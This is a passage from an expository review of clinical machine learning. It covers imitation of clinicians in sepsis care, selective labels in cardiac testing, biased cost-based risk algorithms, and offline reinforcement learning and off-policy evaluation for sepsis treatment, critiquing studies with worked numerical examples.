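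Suppose two similar patients both receive fluid. One then gets an antibiotic and has a rank of 0.9, while the other waits and has a rank of 0.3. If the three decisions have nothing else in common and the ranks are exact, fluid gets a credit of 0.8, the antibiotic 1.0 and waiting −0.2, so that each patient's credits average to that patient's rank. CCHAL converts these credits to weights of about 0.61, 0.70 and 0.15. The method treats the antibiotic as helpful because it appeared in the better case, but it may have appeared there because the patient was less ill.

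CCHAL also scores how critical each decision was by comparing patients who avoided shock with patients who developed it. For each moment in a trajectory, it finds the 15 most similar moments in each group and compares what the clinicians did. The score is 0 if clinicians in both groups took the same actions in the same proportions, and 1 if they had no action in common. If clinicians gave a treatment in 12 of the 15 moments from patients who avoided shock and in 3 of the 15 from patients who developed it, the score is about 0.21 after a small correction for the few cases. Islam then rescales the scores so that the largest is 1, and multiplies each by the decision's credit to get the decision's final weight.

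These comparisons allow for some differences in illness, because CCHAL groups patients by whether they were at risk before treatment and compares them only within each group. But two levels of risk describe sepsis only coarsely, and about 80% of the measurements at Christiana Care and Mayo were missing. Islam filled the gaps with the last known value or an average, so two moments can look similar because neither patient had a recent test.

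The definition of failure also causes a problem. A visit could count as septic shock either because the patient's blood pressure stayed very low or because staff gave any vasopressor. If a doctor gave one early, before the pressure had stayed low for long, a successful visit might be recorded as a failure.

The policies that CCHAL learns copy only the successful cases. It uses the failures again to learn a reward, under which a successful trajectory should outscore a failed one. If J₁ is the total reward of a success and J₂ that of a failure, the model's probability of preferring the success is

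1 / (1 + e^(J₂ − J₁))

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Training raises this probability across all pairs, and the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order change the reward the most.

Islam suggests that CCHAL may also reduce overtreatment, because it gives little weight to moments when the successful and unsuccessful cases look the same. Islam cites a finding that unnecessarily broad antibiotics in sepsis were associated with 22% higher mortality. But reducing the weight of every decision in a given state doesn't change which action is most common there. If all 100 bronchitis visits have a weight of 0.01, the fitted probability of prescribing is 0.7/1, the same as before. The low weight only gives those visits less influence on the fit, so the model's predictions for them may depend more on data from other patients. Islam acknowledges that testing the idea would require labels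 showing which treatments were unnecessary.

### Agreement with clinicians and benefit to patients

CCHAL predicted clinicians' actions better than THEMES in two of the three hospital datasets, with an AUROC of 0.693 against 0.614 at Christiana Care and 0.670 against 0.645 at Mayo. On MIMIC-III the two were practically equal, at 0.934 and 0.935. Islam suggests that MIMIC-III leaves less room for improvement because its patients are all in intensive care and similarly ill.

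The dissertation claims that CCHAL also outperforms HALIDE, but the table comparing CCHAL with other methods doesn't include HALIDE. HALIDE's separate results can't replace that comparison. THEMES scored 0.935 on MIMIC-III in the CCHAL comparison and at most 0.858 in the HALIDE one, so the two sets of tests must have differed in some important way.

Islam also removed parts of CCHAL one at a time: the credit for single decisions, the criticality scores, and the contrast with failed cases in learning the reward. On the Mayo records, the full method had an F1 score of 0.861, and the three reduced versions scored between 0.686 and 0.702. Islam takes this as evidence that every part is necessary, but THEMES, which has none of these parts, scored 0.838. The reduced versions also had lower F1 scores than THEMES in the other two hospital datasets, although they had higher AUROCs than THEMES at Christiana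 Care and Mayo. It is odd that F1 is lower with two of the parts than with none, yet highest with all three, so another group should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

All these scores measure agreement with what clinicians did, so a system loses points for avoiding a clinician's poor decision, as ClinicNet did. A system tested only on cases that ended well still gains points for copying whatever those clinicians did, including treatments that made no difference.

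Islam ran a live trial of a related but simpler imitation method with 104 students and measured whether they learned more. The hospital methods have only been tested offline on old records. The closest thing to evidence of benefit is one Christiana Care patient with abnormal vital signs, whom doctors first treated about eight hours after arrival. CCHAL would have started treatment after 65 minutes. Islam presents this as a prompt response to early warning signs, but the patient may not yet have needed treatment. The record can't show which is right because nobody treated the patient at that point.

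## Finding physician errors from patients' later results

For some decisions, a patient's later results can show whether the doctor was right. For example, a patient with chest pain may collapse from a blocked artery a week after a doctor sends them home without a heart test, or a test the doctor orders may find nothing. Researchers have used such results to look for errors that a whole profession shares, which they can't find by comparing doctors with their colleagues.

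### Results that exist only for tested patients

A test result exists only if somebody ordered the test. This creates the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the answer a model learns to predict. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have chest pain and similar records. Doctors test the 100 who look grey and sweaty, which nobody writes down, and find a blocked artery in 30. Another 9 of the 900 untested patients also have a blockage. A model trained on the test results learns that patients with this record have a 30% risk, but the true risk is 3.9% overall and 1% among the untested.

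*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) suggests using a fact from outside the records, the known prevalence of a disease. If developers know that about 4% of such patients have a blockage, they can work out that roughly 10 of the 900 untested patients have one, but they can't tell which ones.

Another option is to fill the gaps with doctors' own judgement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, and proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If nearly every doctor would leave a certain kind of patient untested, for example, the model could treat that patient as healthy. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that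 combining consistent expert decisions with observed outcomes worked best in every case except the method's known failure mode. But like other methods based on consensus, this approach fails if doctors all overlook the same kind of heart attack.

Selective labels can even make a model rank patients in the wrong order, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Some heart problems, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Suppose that unstable angina affects 5% of patients whether their ECG is normal or abnormal, and that doctors treat the two groups as follows:

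- Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, doctors test 900, and 45 of those have unstable angina (5%).
- Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, doctors test only 90, mostly because of worrying symptoms, and 45 of those have it (50%).

A model trained only on the ECGs and results of tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. Among untested patients, an abnormal ECG is the sign of danger, since 5 of the 100 patients with an abnormal ECG have unstable angina, compared with 5 of the 910 with a normal one.

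Schubert and colleagues found something similar in real patients. They trained three ECG models on 2,437 emergency visits that led to cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or bypass surgery with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. But for 65,854 visits without a heart test, the models predicted death or a major heart problem within 30 days with an AUROC of only 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

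The researchers trained separate models for different heart problems using records from a hospital in Chongqing, and the results depended heavily on the diagnosis. Among the untested American patients, a model for fully or nearly blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.71 for later events, while a model for unstable angina had 0.31. Events followed 34.3% of visits in the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, compared with 5.7% in the tenth with the highest.

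Later events are an imperfect check, because some of these patients probably died of something other than a missed blockage. Still, the results suggest that developers should choose a diagnosis that their model's inputs can reveal, and evaluate the model on patients whom doctors didn't test. Giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested may not be enough. In the paper's simulations, this weighting didn't prevent the reversal unless it used the doctors' hidden information as well as the model's inputs, and developers don't have that information.

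### Which heart tests found something

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used a model to find groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what happened to those patients. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. The study excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as metastatic cancer or dementia, who might gain little from invasive treatment.

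Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation within ten days of 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as useful if the patient then received a stent or open-heart surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. They trained the model on three-quarters of the patients and kept the rest to check it. The model predicted whether a test would be useful from 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, including earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom.

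A group of patients is over-tested when the treatments that follow are worth less than the tests cost. In the paper's notation, this means that

yield < c_T / (τ − c_S)

where the yield is the share of tests that lead to treatment, c_T is the cost of a test, τ is the average value of treating a patient with a positive test, and c_S is the cost of the treatment. To use invented figures, suppose a test costs $10,000, treatment costs $20,000, and its benefit is worth $120,000. Testing is then worthwhile only if at least 10% of tests lead to treatment.

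The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column uses the same risk cutoffs but covers all patients, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Tests leading to treatment | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
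| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Across all patients, testing cost an average of $89,714 per life-year, which is below a common limit of $150,000. But many of the tests were overuse. By the model's predictions, 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per life-year.

Information that doctors had but didn't record can't easily explain this result. If they had good unrecorded reasons to test certain low-risk patients, more of those tests should have led to treatment. However, the standard includes cost, which Fitch and colleagues' definition of appropriate care does not, so some of these tests may have been expensive without being inappropriate. Many were probably both, since catheterisation can cause kidney failure or a stroke.

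### High-risk patients whom nobody tested

The table also shows that doctors left more than 60% of the highest-risk patients untested. These patients have no test results, so the researchers couldn't simply trust the model's predictions for them. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among untested high-risk patients in the checking data, compared with the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. When they added ECGs, which doctors had seen but the model had not been given, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

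They looked instead at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. An "adverse event" meant a late diagnosis of a blockage with heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. But in the highest-risk tenth, again defined by cutoffs from the tested patients, 15.6% had an event, as did 6.8% in the next tenth. These two groups made up only 0.9% of the untested patients.

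Among untested patients, the event rate rose with predicted risk, so this model, unlike the ECG models, ranked them in roughly the right order. One reason may be that it also used predictions of adverse events learned from untested patients.

Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged some patients too frail for treatment. The researchers had already excluded patients whose records suggested this, but the records could have missed some. So they looked at patients who hadn't even had an ECG, a cheap, harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of these patients had an adverse event, more than double the 2% threshold. The rate for all untested patients in that quarter was 7.5%, so doctors did have some information that the model lacked, but not enough to account for the missed cases.

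The study differs from earlier work in how it treats hidden information. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, a 2016 study by Abaluck and colleagues measured undertesting by how far doctors' decisions departed from predicted risk, which assumes that the researchers can estimate risk as well as the doctors could. Counting patients' later events avoids this assumption, but the count includes deaths from any cause, some of which may have had nothing to do with the heart. It also misses non-fatal events treated at other hospitals.

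### Arriving on a different shift

High event rates show that these patients were in danger, but not that testing would have helped them. To check whether it would have, the researchers compared patients across triage shifts, some of which led to more testing than others. Triage staff assess patients on arrival, and what they notice and pass on can affect whether a doctor orders a test. Patients don't choose their shift, so similar patients who arrive at the same hour on different Mondays may have different chances of being tested. Across the hospital's 3,951 shifts during the study, patients were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

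On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. But in the highest-risk fifth, the death rate was about 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, lower among patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than among those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones. This makes it less likely that care was simply better in general on high-testing shifts, because that should have helped other patients too.

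The size of this effect is uncertain, since the standard error of the key estimate is nearly half the estimate. The number of extra tests that produced the benefit is also unclear. On Monday evenings, for example, the tenth of shifts that tested most tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients, and the tenth that tested least tested 16.8%. If those 3 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.6 deaths, almost every extra test saved a life, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere, the paper estimates these rates at 32.3% for the highest-testing quarter of shifts and 5.8% for the lowest, which would mean about one life saved for every ten extra tests, still a large benefit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that doctors undertest high-risk patients than it is of how much testing benefits them.

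Estimates of the number of missing tests also varied widely, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors ordered, depending on which patients the researchers assumed would benefit. The researchers repeated the parts of the analysis that didn't need ECGs or shift times on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people. They classed 52.6% of the tests ordered in these visits as overuse, and estimated that the missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of the number ordered.

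### Why doctors test both too much and too little

Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge risk. Payment for each test could explain why doctors order too many, but not why they also miss patients who need one. The model that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of the same type for actual risk used 224. Doctors weighted the few facts they used fairly well but neglected many others that together mattered. They also gave too much weight to typical symptoms. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. A system trained to copy these doctors would also learn to overvalue chest pain.

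Training a system only on doctors who order fewer tests wouldn't solve the problem. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the highest-testing shifts, but they also tested far fewer of the highest-risk patients, as shown above. A system trained on their decisions would order fewer useless tests but miss more heart attacks.

Doctors can differ in caution (how much risk they accept before testing) or in diagnostic skill (how well they tell sick patients from healthy ones). Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have a blockage. The first tests 100 patients and finds 40 blockages, while the second tests 200 and finds 30. If the second doctor were only more cautious, the extra tests would have found more blockages, so this doctor must be worse at choosing whom to test.

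Less skilled doctors may order more tests because they know they might miss something. Mullainathan and Obermeyer cite a 2019 study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, which found that less skilled radiologists tended to test more. This extra testing can look as if doctors order it because they are paid for it, even when money plays no part. A rule that made all doctors test at the same rate could make the less skilled ones miss more cases.

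Doctors may get better at choosing whom to test as they gain experience. In the heart-attack data, each extra year since residency was associated with testing 0.04 percentage points fewer of the lowest-risk patients and 0.58 points more of the highest-risk ones. Experience may not be the cause, since more experienced doctors may also work different shifts or see different patients. But the pattern suggests that developers choosing doctors for an AI to copy should look at how well each doctor's testing matches patients' risk rather than how many tests the doctor orders.

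### When cost stands in for illness

Even if every patient has a label, it may measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

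The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients, even though it did not use race as an input.

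A patient's cost depends on whether they manage to see a doctor and what the doctor orders, so a model that predicts cost learns how much care people received, much as an order recommender does. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

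They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

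Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They made up 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band, and 26.9% in one that picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives the reduction as 84%. Even a count of chronic conditions may be biased, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases.

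### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Patients can sometimes supply a better label. Doctors judge the severity of knee arthritis partly from a radiologist's grade of an x-ray, and a model trained to reproduce those grades would miss whatever radiologists overlook. In 2021, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the x-ray.

According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from a study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and checked it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. Because the data came from a research study, they didn't depend on which patients doctors chose to x-ray in ordinary care, which reduces the problem of selective labels.

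Black patients reported more knee pain than others. Adjusting for the standard x-ray grade reduced this gap by 9%, according to National Academies slides on the study, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. The ratio between the two was 4.7 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The network's predictions accounted for 2.0 times as much of the income gap as the standard grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap. This suggests that some of the pain the standard grade leaves unexplained comes from damage visible in the knee.

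Severity on an x-ray helps determine who can have knee surgery. Among patients with severe pain, replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's roughly doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery. The study doesn't show that those patients would benefit from an operation, and more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained. It is still an example of a model learning something useful that doctors' judgements leave out.

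### Decisions that later facts can and cannot judge

The heart-attack method works best when an illness that doctors miss soon becomes apparent, and when researchers can observe this in untested patients. A blocked artery often meets both conditions. It also helps if trials have measured how much a treatment benefits patients, and if testing varies for reasons unrelated to how ill patients are.

Many tests don't meet these conditions. If a scan finds a small cancer that would never have caused symptoms, the positive result doesn't show that the scan helped, and counting it as a success would reward overuse. Tests for slow illnesses are also hard to judge, because most patient records cover too short a period.

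Treatments are harder to judge than tests because they change the outcome, and the record doesn't show what would have happened without them. Confounding by indication makes judging them harder still. When doctors give several treatments in a row, each also affects which treatment the patient needs next.

Even where the method works, it judges groups of decisions, not individual ones. In the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, about one test in 90 led to treatment, and the researchers can't tell in advance which one. A developer could train a system to stop recommending the test for that whole group, but the system would then miss the rare patient who needed it. High-risk patients are more difficult because doctors had good reasons, which nobody recorded, for not testing some of them, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer don't propose testing them all. A system could instead alert the doctor to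 the risk and let the doctor, who can see the patient, decide.

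## Learning treatment policies from patient outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning aims to judge treatments from past patient records, even though the treatments themselves affect the results used to judge them. It estimates the results of each treatment and favours those with the best estimates, without trying anything on new patients. It can recommend a treatment that few clinicians chose, whereas giving successful cases more weight still trains a system to predict clinicians' choices.

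### Rewards and values

Developers start by choosing a reward. They may give 100 points if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, or award points whenever a measurement such as blood pressure improves. Survival matters most to patients, but its reward comes only once, after perhaps 20 decisions, so it is hard to tell which decisions helped. Rewards for improved measurements come sooner, but a drug can improve a measurement without helping the patient.

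The system then estimates the value of each action, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect if the clinician takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Most clinical studies use some form of Q-learning, which relies on the equation

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a patient with low blood pressure who gets fluid has an 80% chance of reaching a state worth 90 points and a 20% chance of reaching one worth 40. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, fluid is worth 0.99 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), or 79.2 points. If a vasopressor is worth 83, the system recommends the vasopressor. Training repeats this calculation over all the recorded steps, so that information about who survived gradually works its way back to earlier decisions.

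Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value. If 25 dose combinations are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 4 points too high on average. A chess program would soon try the overrated move, lose, and lower its estimate. A system that learns only from old records never gets this correction, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

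### Reweighting past cases

Another approach is to reweight past cases so that they resemble what a new policy would have done. As with selective labels, the record shows each patient's result only under the treatment they received. Weisenthal shows that the expected utility of a policy π is the average utility of the recorded patients after multiplying each by the weight

w = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where π_b is the behaviour policy. If clinicians gave a drug to one in five patients of some kind and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who got the drug counts five times, standing in for four similar patients who didn't. A trial that assigns treatment by a coin toss is a special case, in which π_b is 0.5 for everyone.

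The weight for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step, so it can become very large. Suppose a new policy always chooses an action that clinicians chose half the time. Over ten steps, only about one trajectory in 1,024 matches the policy throughout, and it gets a weight of 1,024. With 3,000 patients, the estimate would depend on about three of them.

Matsson and colleagues state two assumptions behind this method. First, clinicians must sometimes have taken each action that the new policy takes, in similar patients, because otherwise there are no cases to reweight. Second, the records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, an assumption called no unmeasured confounding. Developers can partly check the first assumption by counting cases, but Weisenthal points out that they cannot verify the second from the data alone.

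Q-learning does not escape these requirements, since its value for an untried dose is only extrapolation.

### When treated patients die more often

Confounding by indication can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose that 200 patients have the same infection, half of them severely, and that doctors mostly treat the severe cases:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
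| Mild | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups, but treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

If the records include severity, reweighting gives the right answer. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Evaluating a policy of treating everyone means weighting each treated severe patient by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each treated mild patient by 1/0.2 = 5. Weighted deaths total 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. For a policy of treating nobody, the same calculation on the untreated patients gives 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60 deaths, or 30%, so the system recommends treatment.

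If the records leave out severity, all 200 patients look alike, and the behaviour policy seems to treat each one with probability 1/2. Every weight is then 2, estimated mortality is 33% with treatment and 18% without, and the system learns to treat nobody. Mortality would rise from 25.5% under the doctors to 30%. More records without severity would not help, and a drug that really did harm could produce the same data.

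Intensive care records include some measures of severity, such as blood pressure, but not how ill a patient looked. Adjusting for the recorded measures will usually remove only part of the bias. The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, for example if doctors withhold surgery from frail patients and nobody records the frailty.

### Staying close to clinicians

Because the estimates may be wrong, developers often combine them with imitation. Weisenthal writes the combined objective as

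maximise over π: E_π[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂)

where π̂ is a policy that imitates clinicians, d measures the distance between the two policies, and λ sets the penalty for departing from clinicians' practice.

Consider the mild patients in the example. Treatment lowers their mortality by 5 percentage points, so let it be worth 5 points of utility. If p is the probability of treating and the penalty is the squared distance from the doctors' 20%, the objective is

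5p − λ(p − 0.2)²

plus a constant. The best p is 0.2 + 2.5/λ, up to a maximum of 1. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the system treats everyone. At λ = 5 it treats 70% of these patients, at λ = 25 it treats 30%, and at λ = 1,000 it treats 20.25%, which is practically the same as copying the doctors.

The penalty does harm here because the estimate is right and the doctors undertreat. But if the records leave out severity, treatment appears to make outcomes 15 points worse, and the doctors appear to treat half of all patients. The system would then treat nobody without a penalty, but with λ = 75 it treats 40% of patients, so most who would have received the treatment still do.

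The same penalty preserves errors that doctors share. Suppose the records correctly show that an antibiotic lowers a bronchitis patient's outcome by 5 points, and doctors prescribe it in 70% of visits. With λ = 75, the system still prescribes it in about 67% of visits. The system can't distinguish the two cases, since in both the estimates disagree with common practice. Evidence from outside the records, such as a trial showing that antibiotics don't help in bronchitis, could justify a smaller penalty for that decision. Weisenthal acknowledges that λ is hard to choose, though clinicians make a similar choice when they weigh their own judgement against what colleagues usually do.

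Some methods use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Matsson and colleagues propose taking the most common treatments for a patient's group, say the top three, and choosing the one with the best average outcome. Considering more treatments gives the system more freedom but makes its policy harder to evaluate. Batch-constrained Q-learning excludes any action that clinicians would take with less than a set probability. This prevents the system from recommending an untested dose, but if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, the limit may also exclude the correct treatment.

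### The AI Clinician and its four-hour steps

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive care records how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis. Its training rewarded patient survival, and the researchers estimated from old records that its policy would do better than the clinicians. The study was retrospective, so no patient received treatment on the system's advice.

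The system became a model for later work. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies, including the AI Clinician, and 11 of them divided patient records into four-hour steps. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment, and criticised such long steps because they could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Guidelines published the same year by Omer Gottesman and colleagues address the danger of learning policies that go beyond the treatments in the data. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors helped write them.

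Sun and Tang tested whether the length of the time steps matters. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.09.

The policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall when the researchers modelled clinicians' behaviour by looking up similar past cases. The two-hour policy had an estimated value of 96.26 on one-hour data (95% confidence interval 94.12 to 97.98) and 94.87 on four-hour data (92.65 to 96.80). The four-hour result is not clearly better than the clinicians' value. The policies also chose doses in quite different proportions from clinicians, which Sun and Tang say may limit their clinical usefulness.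 The study did not test the policies on patients.

The discount factor further complicates the comparison, because Sun and Tang set it at 0.99 per step during training, whatever the length of the step. A reward of 100 for survival 80 hours later is therefore worth about 45 points with one-hour steps and 82 with four-hour steps. So the policies differed in how heavily their training discounted later rewards, as well as in how often they could act.

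### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In a larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin. They developed their rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

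Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the system chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). In the outside hospitals, the system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with the doctors' 0.37.

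After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). An estimate made by reweighting past cases also favoured the rule in the pooled data, but among the 628 California patients it was too uncertain to show a benefit. The results were not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward the same weight.

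Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, question the study's reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so twenty reductions could offset a death, ignoring discounting. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the reward favours it to some extent even if patients live no longer. Kalimouttou and colleagues found an estimated gain when they counted only deaths, but they had still trained the rule on the combined reward. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the training with a reward in which the smaller gains can never outweigh a death. The test with equal weights doesn't settle this, because it made death count for less.

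Confounding is also a concern. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues say that antibiotics and culture results were missing too. An unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it was associated with both following the rule and survival, each by a factor of about 1.46. Prompt, effective antibiotics might be such a variable if the doctors who gave them also started vasopressin early.

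Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for this kind of bias. For example, they tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, which treatment shouldn't affect, and found no significant association. This is evidence against some errors in the analysis, but it can't rule out that the analysis left out a cause of death, such as late antibiotics.

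The researchers also compared the rule with weak alternatives. These were simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and they did worse than doctors' usual practice. Murray and colleagues argue that 0.25 would have been a more relevant threshold. Without a comparison at that threshold, it is unclear whether patients would benefit more from an individualised rule than from starting vasopressin earlier in general.

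### Insulin, steroids and predicted severity

*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) places each decision after a blood glucose measurement rather than at fixed time steps. Staff would naturally consider at that point whether to maintain, change or stop a patient's insulin drip. The dataset, drawn from MIMIC-IV, contains 376,310 of these decisions from 12,209 intensive care patients.

The reward in their experiments is calculated from the next glucose reading. It peaks at 0.51 for a reading of about 112 mg/dL and falls to about −0.08 at 60 and −0.07 at 200. A low reading of 60 therefore receives about the same penalty as a high reading of 200, which is a clinical judgement that a developer might overlook in the formula. The dataset also records survival, but the reward does not depend on it.

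The learned policies had higher estimated rewards than the clinicians' decisions. Two versions of the same algorithm learned different policies depending on whether they discounted rewards by the number of decisions or by the minutes between them. This supports the criticism of fixed time steps. However, the evaluation was retrospective, and the researchers present their work as a baseline for future studies, not as evidence for changing insulin doses.

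In *ClinSDT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a system to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. They used 13,011 trajectories from MIMIC-III and 52,380 from MIMIC-IV, with a reward for each fall in SAPS-II, a score of how ill a patient is. A small language model turns descriptions of the patient's condition, response to treatment and current risks into extra inputs. A separate transformer chooses the doses, and a forecasting model predicts how the patient will respond.

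Over ten steps on MIMIC-III, ClinSDT had a predicted improvement of 8.75 points, compared with 2.94 for the best competing method. On MIMIC-IV, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. These improvements were in simulated patients, and no real patient received the recommended doses.

Research on other sepsis drugs is similar. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a steroid-dosing policy on MIMIC-IV with one-day time steps and checked it on eICU database records.

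### How old records can flatter a policy

All these studies rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses data from patients whom clinicians treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. This method can make a poor policy look good in several ways.

The estimate may depend on very few patients. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each patient's weight. In the 200-patient example, the policy of treating everyone has an effective sample size of 64. In Sun and Tang's study, one policy had an estimated survival of 96.88%, well above the clinicians' 94.09%, but its effective sample size was 2.19 out of roughly 2,750 test stays. If about 94% of patients survive, two patients chosen at random will both survive 89% of the time. A policy no better than the clinicians would then usually get a perfect score.

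Choosing the best of many policies makes this worse, because the highest estimate is often high by chance. To guard against this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size when selecting policies. The minimum for this comparison was 70, but the effective sample size on the final test data was still only 2.19. They report such cases openly, but a paper that gave only the survival estimate would make the policy look successful.

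The reported estimate may also be for a slightly different policy from the one recommended. If a policy always picks one action in a given state, the estimate gives zero weight to every trajectory in which clinicians departed from it, which can leave almost no patients to average over. Sun and Tang therefore evaluated a mixture that took the recommended action 90% of the time and otherwise acted like the clinicians. This makes the estimate more stable but moves the evaluated policy closer to existing practice.

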